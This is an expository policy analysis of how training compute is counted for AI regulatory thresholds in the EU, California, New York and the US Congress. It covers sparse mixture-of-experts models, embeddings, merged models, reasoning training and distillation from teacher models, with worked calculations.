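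*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends including the compute of all the experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them. But a count based on active parameters, those used for each token, already includes the training of every expert. Suppose a layer has four experts with a million parameters each, and its router sends each of 1,000 tokens to one of them. If each expert receives 250 tokens, then at six FLOP per parameter per token, training all four takes 4 × 6 × 10⁶ × 250 = 6 × 10⁹ FLOP. Multiplying the million active parameters by six and by all 1,000 tokens gives the same figure. Using the total of four million parameters would give 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, four times the compute actually used.

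Hooker's concern is reasonable, since counting only active parameters can make a sparse model look weaker than it is. But counting operations that the model never performs is a poor correction, because it depends on how many experts are idle and not on what they contribute.

The choice of count can also have consequences outside the AI Act. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 legal commentary by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies. The rule requires notification of certain deals involving an AI system trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and prohibits certain deals above 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 falls in the notification range when its compute is counted correctly, but the incorrect count would put it above the prohibition threshold.

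### A recommender with a 64-billion-parameter table

The shortcut fails more severely for a recommender. Suppose a hypothetical recommender has an embedding table with 500 million rows of 128 numbers each, or 64 billion parameters. Its dense network has 10 million parameters, and the company trains the model on a trillion examples.

Nearly all the operations are in the network, so training takes about 6 × 10⁷ × 10¹² = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table adds very little. If each example reads 26 rows, training updates about 3,300 of the table's numbers at a cost of a few operations each, or roughly 10,000 FLOP, compared with 60 million in the network. Someone who put the total parameter count into the shortcut would get 6 × (6.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 6,400 times too high and above the Commission's figure of 10²³ for general-purpose models. (The recommender wouldn't count as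 general-purpose in any case, because it doesn't generate language or images.)

The hardware method can also be wrong for recommenders, which spend much of their training time moving table rows between chips, so their arithmetic utilisation can be very low. Suppose the company trains its recommender on eight A100s for ten days. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a true count of 6 × 10¹⁹ means a utilisation of just under 3%. An official who assumed the 50% that the Commission uses in its examples would get an estimate 18 times too high. That error is far smaller than the shortcut's, and the company can avoid it by measuring its utilisation.

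Counted correctly, compute keeps classical recommenders far below every threshold in current law, however large their tables grow.

### Tied and untied embeddings

The Commission's annex lists eight models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters, to show how much compute developers use at this size. Two of the language models fall on unexpected sides of 10²³ FLOP:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
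|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | About 870 | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Model A has six times as many parameters as Model C, but Model C processed eleven times as many tokens. Model A therefore meets recital 98's minimum of a billion parameters but falls below the compute figure that the Commission derived from that minimum. Model C reaches the compute figure but has fewer than a billion parameters.

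Model C is also small enough that how its embeddings are treated could change its classification. A language model uses its vocabulary twice, to look up tokens at the input and in the multiplication that scores possible next tokens at the output. Some models have a separate array for each use (untied embeddings), while others share one array (tied embeddings). A tied array counts once as parameters, and all of it is used in the output multiplication.

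The Commission doesn't give Model C's vocabulary or the width of its rows. Suppose it has 150,000 tokens with 1,000 numbers each, so that one array holds 150 million of the model's 600 million parameters. The results would be:

| | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in embedding arrays | 150 million | 300 million |
| Parameters that take part in multiplications | 600 million | 450 million |
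| Compute from those parameters (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²² |
| Compute if all embeddings are left out (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²² |

Using total parameters in the shortcut gives the right answer for the tied model but is a third too high for the untied one, which would fall just below 10²³.

The bottom row matches the count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for its formula. The paper leaves out embeddings, including the multiplication at the output. The Commission's text is inconsistent about whether to count them. It defines P as the total number of parameters, but a footnote calls 6 × P × D the "non-embedding compute". For a model this small, the two readings can give results on opposite sides of the threshold.

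The same footnote seems to contain a slip about attention. Under its condition, a model is large enough for the shortcut if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Even with a context of 120,000 tokens, a model would need only well over 10,000 parameters, which every language model has. Kaplan and colleagues instead compare a twelfth of the context with the model's width, the length of the vector for each token. With a width of 1,000 and a context of 4,000 tokens, attention adds about a third to the compute of the other layers. That would bring even the untied version of Model C to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

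The 10²³ figure is only indicative, so a provider this close to it can look at what the model does. California's threshold is fixed, but it applies to models so large that embeddings hardly affect the total.

### Models built from trained models

The models discussed so far each had a single training run, but developers also combine models they have already trained. They can merge several models of the same shape by averaging their parameters, or they can use trained models as the experts in a new mixture and add a router. The compute used to train the original models then has to count towards the new model in some way.

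Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They argue that such a mixture mostly uses abilities its parts already had, so they recommend counting only the largest component's compute, which would be 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, if a developer combines existing weights or starts a new model from them, the compute used for all the combined weights counts towards the total.

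The two rules can classify the same model differently. If a developer combines eight independently trained models that each used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest-component rule gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the Commission's rule gives 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Any training after the combination adds to both figures.

However, the parts often share a base model. Suppose all eight began as copies of a model that took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and each then received another 2 × 10²³ FLOP of specialised training. Adding up the eight separate totals would count the base model eight times. For merged models, Erben and colleagues advise counting a shared base once and adding the compute unique to each part, which here gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ + 8 × (2 × 10²³) = 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines don't discuss shared bases, but this is the natural way to apply them, since the base model was trained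 only once.

Erben and colleagues propose different rules for merged models and mixtures, but it is hard to see why. Both contain parameters from every part, and both may be less capable than a single model trained with the combined compute. The Commission's rule will therefore overstate the capability of some combined models, while the largest-component rule will understate that of others. The Commission's rule is safer as a first filter because providers can try to rebut the presumption if it overstates their model's capability, whereas nobody has to notify the Commission about the models that the largest-component rule misses. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use the largest-component rule to hide compute, and they suggest revisiting their advice if that happens.

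Neither rule resolves how to treat an ensemble, in which several complete models answer and software picks or averages their answers. Erben and colleagues would not add up the models' compute, because the models keep separate weights. Hooker objects that an ensemble often outperforms each of its members, and that many commercial products are chains of models that may not be powerful individually. Under either rule, a threshold for single models doesn't account for the capability of the combined system.

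### The case for compute as a first filter

Counting compute accurately is worthwhile only if compute helps predict risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best available first filter, partly because developers know it early and outsiders can check it. They also argue that it is hard to manipulate, because with a given design and training method, a developer can't cut compute without making the model worse. Benchmark scores and parameter counts are easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark or remove parameters after training with little loss of ability.

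They also argue that a high compute threshold spares universities and small companies because reaching it is expensive. They estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final training run. The protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

Heim and Koessler rank the possible measures in what they call a first pass. The rankings are their own judgements and not measurements:

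| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of manipulation | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

They rank parameters below compute partly because a mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters without necessarily adding capability. Extra experts usually do add some capability, though, as the experiment by Cheng and colleagues showed. Their dense model and their mixture-of-experts model took about the same training compute because they had the same active parameters and training data. Training compute therefore doesn't reflect the difference in capability between the two models, while total parameters overstate it.

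### Hooker's objections

Hooker argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Much of her evidence is about small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open language models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon, an earlier model with 180 billion.

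These comparisons use parameter counts, and the differences in compute are smaller. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only five times as much compute. Compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order, so Hooker's point holds, but less strongly.

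She also points out that neither the EU nor the Biden administration justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her best example of a badly placed threshold is the 10²³ operations that the revoked executive order set for biological models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold, without appearing to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier models. Using one threshold for all models is also a problem because models that serve many languages need more compute to do equally well in each, so they reach the threshold sooner than an English-only model.

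Another objection is that compute doesn't reflect what developers do to make a model safer. Two models with the same training compute get the same classification even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. This matters less for a trigger than for a final assessment of risk, and the Commission deliberately ignores safeguards at this stage anyway.

Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's objections point by point. They accept that better algorithms will let smaller models catch up, but reply that the Commission can designate such models individually. They agree that legislators should explain their thresholds, and justify their own by the aim of covering only the most advanced models. They respond to the complaint that laws don't specify how to count compute by setting out detailed counting rules, and the Commission has since published its own. That objection is now largely resolved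 in the EU, apart from ambiguities such as those over embeddings.

Designation is a less satisfying answer for small models. It can bring in a capable model that used little compute, but the regulator first has to learn about the model from something other than compute. Designation is also unavailable under laws like California's, which have no procedure for it.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile would solve the problem Kumar and Manning describe, that a fixed threshold covers more models every year. An index could reflect capability better, but regulators couldn't calculate it until they had test results. Heim and Koessler favor compute largely because it avoids that wait. They and Hooker agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, since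 Heim and Koessler also want capability tests to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

### Reasoning training

Newer training methods create a different problem, because some add much more ability than others for the same amount of compute. In an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI gave o1 additional reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute, and argues that using the same amount for additional ordinary training would have changed the scores very little.

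The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 is based on GPT-4o, and because o1 also uses more computation on each answer, which accounts for part of the gain.

DeepSeek is a clearer case because it published more about its methods. It made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. These steps used about a fifth as much compute as the original training. They raised the total from the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated earlier to about 3.9 × 10²⁴, still well below 10²⁵.

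Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in the first, large training run, because later stages usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model. The EU and California count the later stages too. Their approach now looks better, since Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. But counting the later stages is only a partial solution, because a simple sum gives every operation the same weight, whatever its effect. Weighting operations by their effect would require knowing how much each stage contributes, which Epoch AI says researchers understand poorly.

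Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, so a threshold can pick out models to examine even if it predicts their abilities poorly. This is a good argument for a filter aimed at the leading models, but a much weaker one for a rule meant to find every model above a certain level of ability.

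### What sparse models gain from the same compute

Mixture-of-experts models raise the same difficulty by design, before any reasoning training. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite them among the efficient designs that could make compute thresholds obsolete, and worry that thresholds will steer developers towards such designs for legal reasons. Developers already have a strong reason to choose these designs, which cost less to train and run, so a threshold probably adds little to the trend.

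The effect on classification could be large. The advantage of sparse models varies with their design and compute budget, but one model described earlier needed less than a seventh of the compute of its dense equivalent. DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP if its advantage were only about threefold. A sevenfold advantage would make it equivalent to a dense model trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the EU would presume to have systemic risk.

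The amount of text needed to reach the threshold shows how differently it treats the two designs. The figures here come from the rule of six with active parameters and leave out later training stages:

| Model | Design | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 405 billion | 4 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | Mixture of experts | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
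| Llama 2 70B | Dense | 70 billion | 24 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 37 billion | 45 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Mixture of experts | 6 billion | 280 trillion |

Kimi K3 would exceed the threshold if it were trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Model C was. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would need nearly eight times as many tokens, although it scores about as well as a predecessor trained with nine times as much compute.

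Leading developers' models vary in sparsity, and dense models are still in use, so a regulator can't account for the efficiency of sparse models just by lowering the compute threshold. A threshold low enough to include the most efficient sparse models would also include many older dense models that are much weaker. If every leading developer used equally sparse models, compute would still rank them sensibly, and a lower threshold would be enough.

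Regulators could correct for this more precisely by measuring effective compute, which is the compute a standard older method would have needed to reach the same performance. A sparse model that needed only a seventh of that compute would then count as having used seven times its actual compute. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers disagree about which performance test to use, and the developer can't calculate effective compute until it has trained the model, at which point a regulator could use the test scores directly.

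The more practical remedy for sparse models is to keep counting the operations actually performed in training, and to let the regulator also cover models below the threshold that perform much better than is typical for their compute. Annex XIII already allows this in the EU.

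## Distilled models and the compute of their teachers

Sparse models can perform better than their training compute suggests because of their design, and distilled models can because they learn from another model, called the teacher. A count of the operations used to train the distilled model leaves out those used to train the teacher. The European Commission and several American legislators have had to decide how much of the teacher's compute, if any, to include.

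### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, the text supplies the right answer, which is the one token that actually comes next. In probability matching, the teacher supplies a target for every token:

1. The teacher reads a training text and computes its probabilities for the next token at each position.
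2. The student reads the same text and computes its own.
3. The training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the models have to predict the last word of "She poured the tea into a cup". With the usual measure of error, training raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability.

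| Word | Student's probability | Target from the text | Push | Target from the teacher | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| mug | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| bowl | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| shovel | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Ordinary training lowers the scores of both "mug", a good answer, and "shovel", while training on the teacher's targets raises the score of "mug" and lowers only that of "shovel". The student learns about several words from a single position, so it can learn more from the same text.

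This method requires the teacher's probabilities and normally a student with the same vocabulary, so companies mostly use it with their own models or open-weight ones. Epoch AI reports, for example, that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

The other method needs only the teacher's answers, so it works with any model that a developer can query over the internet. The developer collects questions and has the teacher answer each one, often several times. The developer then filters out the bad answers, for instance by checking a calculation or running a program, and trains the student on the remaining text as on any other text.

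Epoch AI calls this synthetic data generation and uses "distillation" only for probability matching. The distinction matters legally because the European Commission has separate rules for distillation and synthetic data.

Some developers combine the methods in on-policy distillation. The student generates an answer, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token of that answer, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

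### Three costs

Both methods use compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the probabilities or text, and to train the student. A developer who uses human-written text needs compute only to train the model itself, as Erben and colleagues point out in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training it takes 6. If the teacher and student process the same tokens, running the teacher therefore takes more compute than training the student when the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters.

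Suppose a dense teacher has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student with 10 billion parameters from scratch on 30 trillion tokens. In one version, the teacher supplies probabilities for all 30 trillion tokens. In the other, the teacher generates 100 billion tokens of answers, the developer keeps 20 billion, and the student trains on these along with ordinary text.

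| Compute (FLOP) | Probability matching | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²² |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Student and running | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| All three | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

Both versions of the student are well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only the student's training counts, and both are above it if training and running the teacher count too. If running the teacher counts but training it does not, the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is above the threshold and the student trained on the teacher's text is below it.

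Generating text doesn't always take so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's main training run, though Epoch calls phi-4 an extreme case.

### How much ability reaches the student

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT was built for fairly simple language tasks, however, and its teacher was small by today's standards.

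DeepSeek published a more demanding test in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It further trained open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from a version of R1. The table gives percentage scores for R1, three students based on Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
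|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The largest of these students scored within ten points of R1 on every test and far above the model of the same size trained without a teacher, but the extra training added little to its total compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and were each used twice, this stage took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much, to train the original model on 18 trillion tokens.

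That original training took nearly as much compute as the teacher's, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the student is dense. If a rule counted all of R1's training compute toward the student's total, that total would be only about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. This reduction depends on having a strong teacher model, and the 1,800 GPU-hours don't include the teacher's training.

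In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared distillation with ordinary training, including cases where the developer must also train the teacher. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's prediction error, which depends on the student's size, the number of tokens it reads, and the teacher's own error. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher already existed or would serve several students, provided that the student's training wasn't too long. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, using all the compute to train the student in the ordinary way worked better.

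In the worked example, the student's own 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore probably understates its ability, but 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP overstates it, because a model of the same size would probably do better if its developer used that much compute to train it directly. The right figure lies between the two, and none of these studies gives a general way to find it.

### What students fail to inherit

DeepSeek's smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% of its score on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, it scored less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. A student can learn how to work through problems from its teacher's text, but it can store far fewer facts, and long chains of reasoning give it more chances to make a mistake.

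Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model can perform worse when its teacher becomes too strong for it, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

Narrow tests can hide these losses. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after specialised training on synthetic data. This training took about 2% of the model's original compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63% by similar means. They add that such small models seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects.

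*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. But the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge and other tasks that the training answers barely covered. DeepSeek's results are much better, partly because its base models were stronger and its examples were worked solutions to problems with checkable answers.

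Safety training may not carry over either. A student can learn when to refuse a request only if its training examples include refusals, and a set of mathematics solutions has none. A student can therefore be less capable than its teacher but more likely to answer dangerous requests, which matters for a rule about weapons knowledge.

### The Commission's rules

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, and so for the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. The student in the worked example passes that threshold on its own. To find out whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has to estimate cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Two provisions deal with teachers and their output:

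- The provider can leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation.
- The provider has to include the compute that generated synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a teacher writes 100 samples and the provider keeps ten, all 100 count.

Public teacher-written data are exempt because a provider may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. A dataset can therefore add to one model's compute total while its developer keeps it private, but add nothing to the total of another model trained on it after publication.

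The guidelines don't mention the forward passes a teacher makes in probability matching. These passes probably count under the general rule, because they clearly contribute to the student's capabilities and the exemption covers only the teacher's own training. A provider could argue that probabilities aren't synthetic data in the ordinary sense. The classification in the worked example depends on whether the passes count.

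### A student and teacher from the same company

The European Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, "rather than giving rise to new models". It names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A small model that a company distils from its own large one might therefore be the same model in law, and would share the teacher's classification. For the student that matched probabilities, the possible readings are:

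| Status of the student | Compute that counts (FLOP) | Presumed to have systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the teacher | At least 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Separate model that started from the teacher's weights | At least 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Separate model, teacher's passes count | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Separate model, teacher's passes don't count | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |

A student trained only on the teacher's text would be below the threshold whenever it counts as a separate model with its own weights, because generating that text adds about 2% to the student's total compute.

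The case for calling the student a separate model is fairly strong if it had its own pre-training run, since a lifecycle begins with such a run. Also, the exemption for parent models would have little effect on in-house distillation if every student belonged to its teacher's lifecycle. But the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently expected that the two might sometimes be the same model. That wording would fit self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

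The answer is clearer when a student starts with some of its teacher's weights. The teacher's training then counts, as it does for any model built from existing weights. Some developers make a student this way by removing layers from the teacher and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. DistilBERT, for example, started with every second layer of its teacher.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines more broadly. In its view, anyone who distils a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must take that teacher model's compute into account, so the student remains general-purpose. This is right if the student reuses the teacher's weights or belongs to the teacher's lifecycle. As a general rule, though, it is hard to reconcile with the exemption for parent models or with a definition limited to compute that directly updates the parameters.

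### A teacher from another company

The single-lifecycle rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. If a company trains a new model from scratch on the outputs of another company's model, the natural reading is that it has made a separate model. The company then leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate any non-public text, even though it ran on someone else's chips. The company may have no good way to estimate that compute if it doesn't know the teacher's size. For example, phi-4's teacher was GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't published its number of parameters.

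DeepSeek's student models are a different case because DeepSeek built them from other companies' small models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the extra training used roughly a thousandth of that.

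If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

The criterion rests on the assumption that changing a model's abilities significantly takes a large amount of compute, and distillation is the clearest exception. DLA Piper has seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute, so it thinks a significant change could occur well below that threshold. The Commission could agree, because the criterion is only indicative. But a company that relies on the threshold alone would conclude that it has no duties for a model whose abilities it has transformed.

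### The criteria in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training.

They conclude that when a student model is trained to match a teacher's output probabilities, the compute used to run the teacher counts, but the compute used to train it doesn't if the teacher stays fixed. If two interdependent models are trained together, the training compute of both counts. They would exclude all the compute behind reusable text, including the compute that generated it, because the developer could use the same text to train other models. They acknowledge that this exclusion fits poorly with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

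Their treatment of probabilities doesn't quite follow from their test. The probabilities a teacher assigns to a fixed text depend on the text and the teacher, not on the student. A developer can therefore save them and train a second student on them, just as it can reuse written answers. The signal clearly depends on the student's current state only in on-policy distillation, where the teacher processes text the student has just generated.

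Erben and colleagues' practical objections to counting the compute used to generate text are stronger. One developer might keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred, so the same useful example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The Commission's rule to count every sample is definite, but it gives a wasteful developer a higher total for the same data. Erben and colleagues also warn against treating a company that generates its data in-house differently from one that buys it.

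### California, New York and Congress

California's compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. This wording fits a student that starts from its teacher's weights, but it doesn't naturally fit one with new weights, because the developer has used the teacher without modifying it. The law doesn't mention the compute used to run a teacher.

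New York's legislature initially set a separate test for distilled models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), a model also counted as a frontier model if its developer produced it by knowledge distillation from a model above the act's main compute and cost thresholds and spent more than $5 million on compute for it. The act's definition of distillation covered using either a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

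This clause covered a student if its teacher was a frontier model and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, so there was no need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. The act valued compute at average cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student in the worked example used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would not have been covered even if its teacher had been a frontier model.

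The clause was limited in two other ways. It applied only to students of models that qualified by their own compute, so it did not cover a student's student. The duties applied only to large developers, and a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models to count as one. A startup that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered the leading laboratories' smaller models.

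The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

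The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has no such clause either. It counts only the original training of "such model" and later changes to it, which leaves even less room than California's wording to count a teacher's compute.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Training the teacher | Running the teacher |
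|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 10²³ FLOP | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| European Commission, 10²⁵ FLOP | Counts only if the student reuses its weights or is the same model | Counts for non-public text, probably for probabilities |
| Erben and colleagues | Doesn't count if the teacher is fixed | Counts for probabilities, not for reusable text |
| California, and New York as amended | Counts only if the student is a modified version of the teacher | Not mentioned |
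| New York as passed in 2025 | Not added, but a frontier teacher could bring in the student | Not mentioned |

### Whether to charge the teacher's compute to the student

The argument for counting a teacher's compute toward its student's total is that legislators use compute as an indicator of ability, and much of a student's ability may come from its teacher. Epoch AI warns that thresholds will underestimate a growing number of models as leading developers adopt distillation, because the usual count omits the upstream compute that largely determines what a student can learn.

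A trigger classifies each model separately, so the teacher's compute can count in full toward every student's total. If a company distils ten students from one teacher, the teacher's 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP appears in eleven totals. Critics can object that this is double counting. It would be a serious error in an estimate of how much computing the company did, but nobody adds up the totals to classify a model. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would be worse, since a student doesn't become less capable when its developer trains another.

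A better objection to counting all of a teacher's training compute toward each student is that it makes the students harder to tell apart, especially when the teacher is large. DeepSeek's students with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters scored 29% and 73% on AIME 2024. Their own compute differs by a factor of about 20, but adding R1's training compute to both reduces that to less than two.

For the same reason, counting all of the teacher's training compute towards the student would include many harmless models. *AI Essentials*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes companies that distil a large general model into a small one for analysing medical records or legal contracts. Suppose such a model has 100 million parameters and trains on a billion tokens of the example teacher's text. Its own training takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, but adding the teacher's training would make the total 40 million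 times as large and put it over the EU's threshold. The AI Act's other conditions would still exclude a model that can only sort contracts, because it isn't general-purpose, but they wouldn't exclude a small, weak chatbot with the same teacher.

The regulator also has to know which model was the teacher. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of synthetic text, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. Teachers can also be trained on the outputs of other models, and ordinary web pages now contain text from many models, so counting all the teachers' compute would require a rule for how far back to go.

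A dispute between governments shows how hard this is to establish. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Even if the agencies are right about which models were the teachers, the accusation doesn't show how many tokens those models generated or how much compute they had used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is still calling for standards for tracing distillation to its source.

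The Commission probably counts the compute used for the teacher's forward passes but not for its training. This avoids some of these problems, because the amount counted depends on how much the developer used the teacher. But it is a poor measure of what the student learned. In the worked example, matching the teacher's probabilities uses 300 times as much teacher compute as having the teacher write text, yet DeepSeek's results show that a modest amount of well-chosen text can pass on a great deal of ability.

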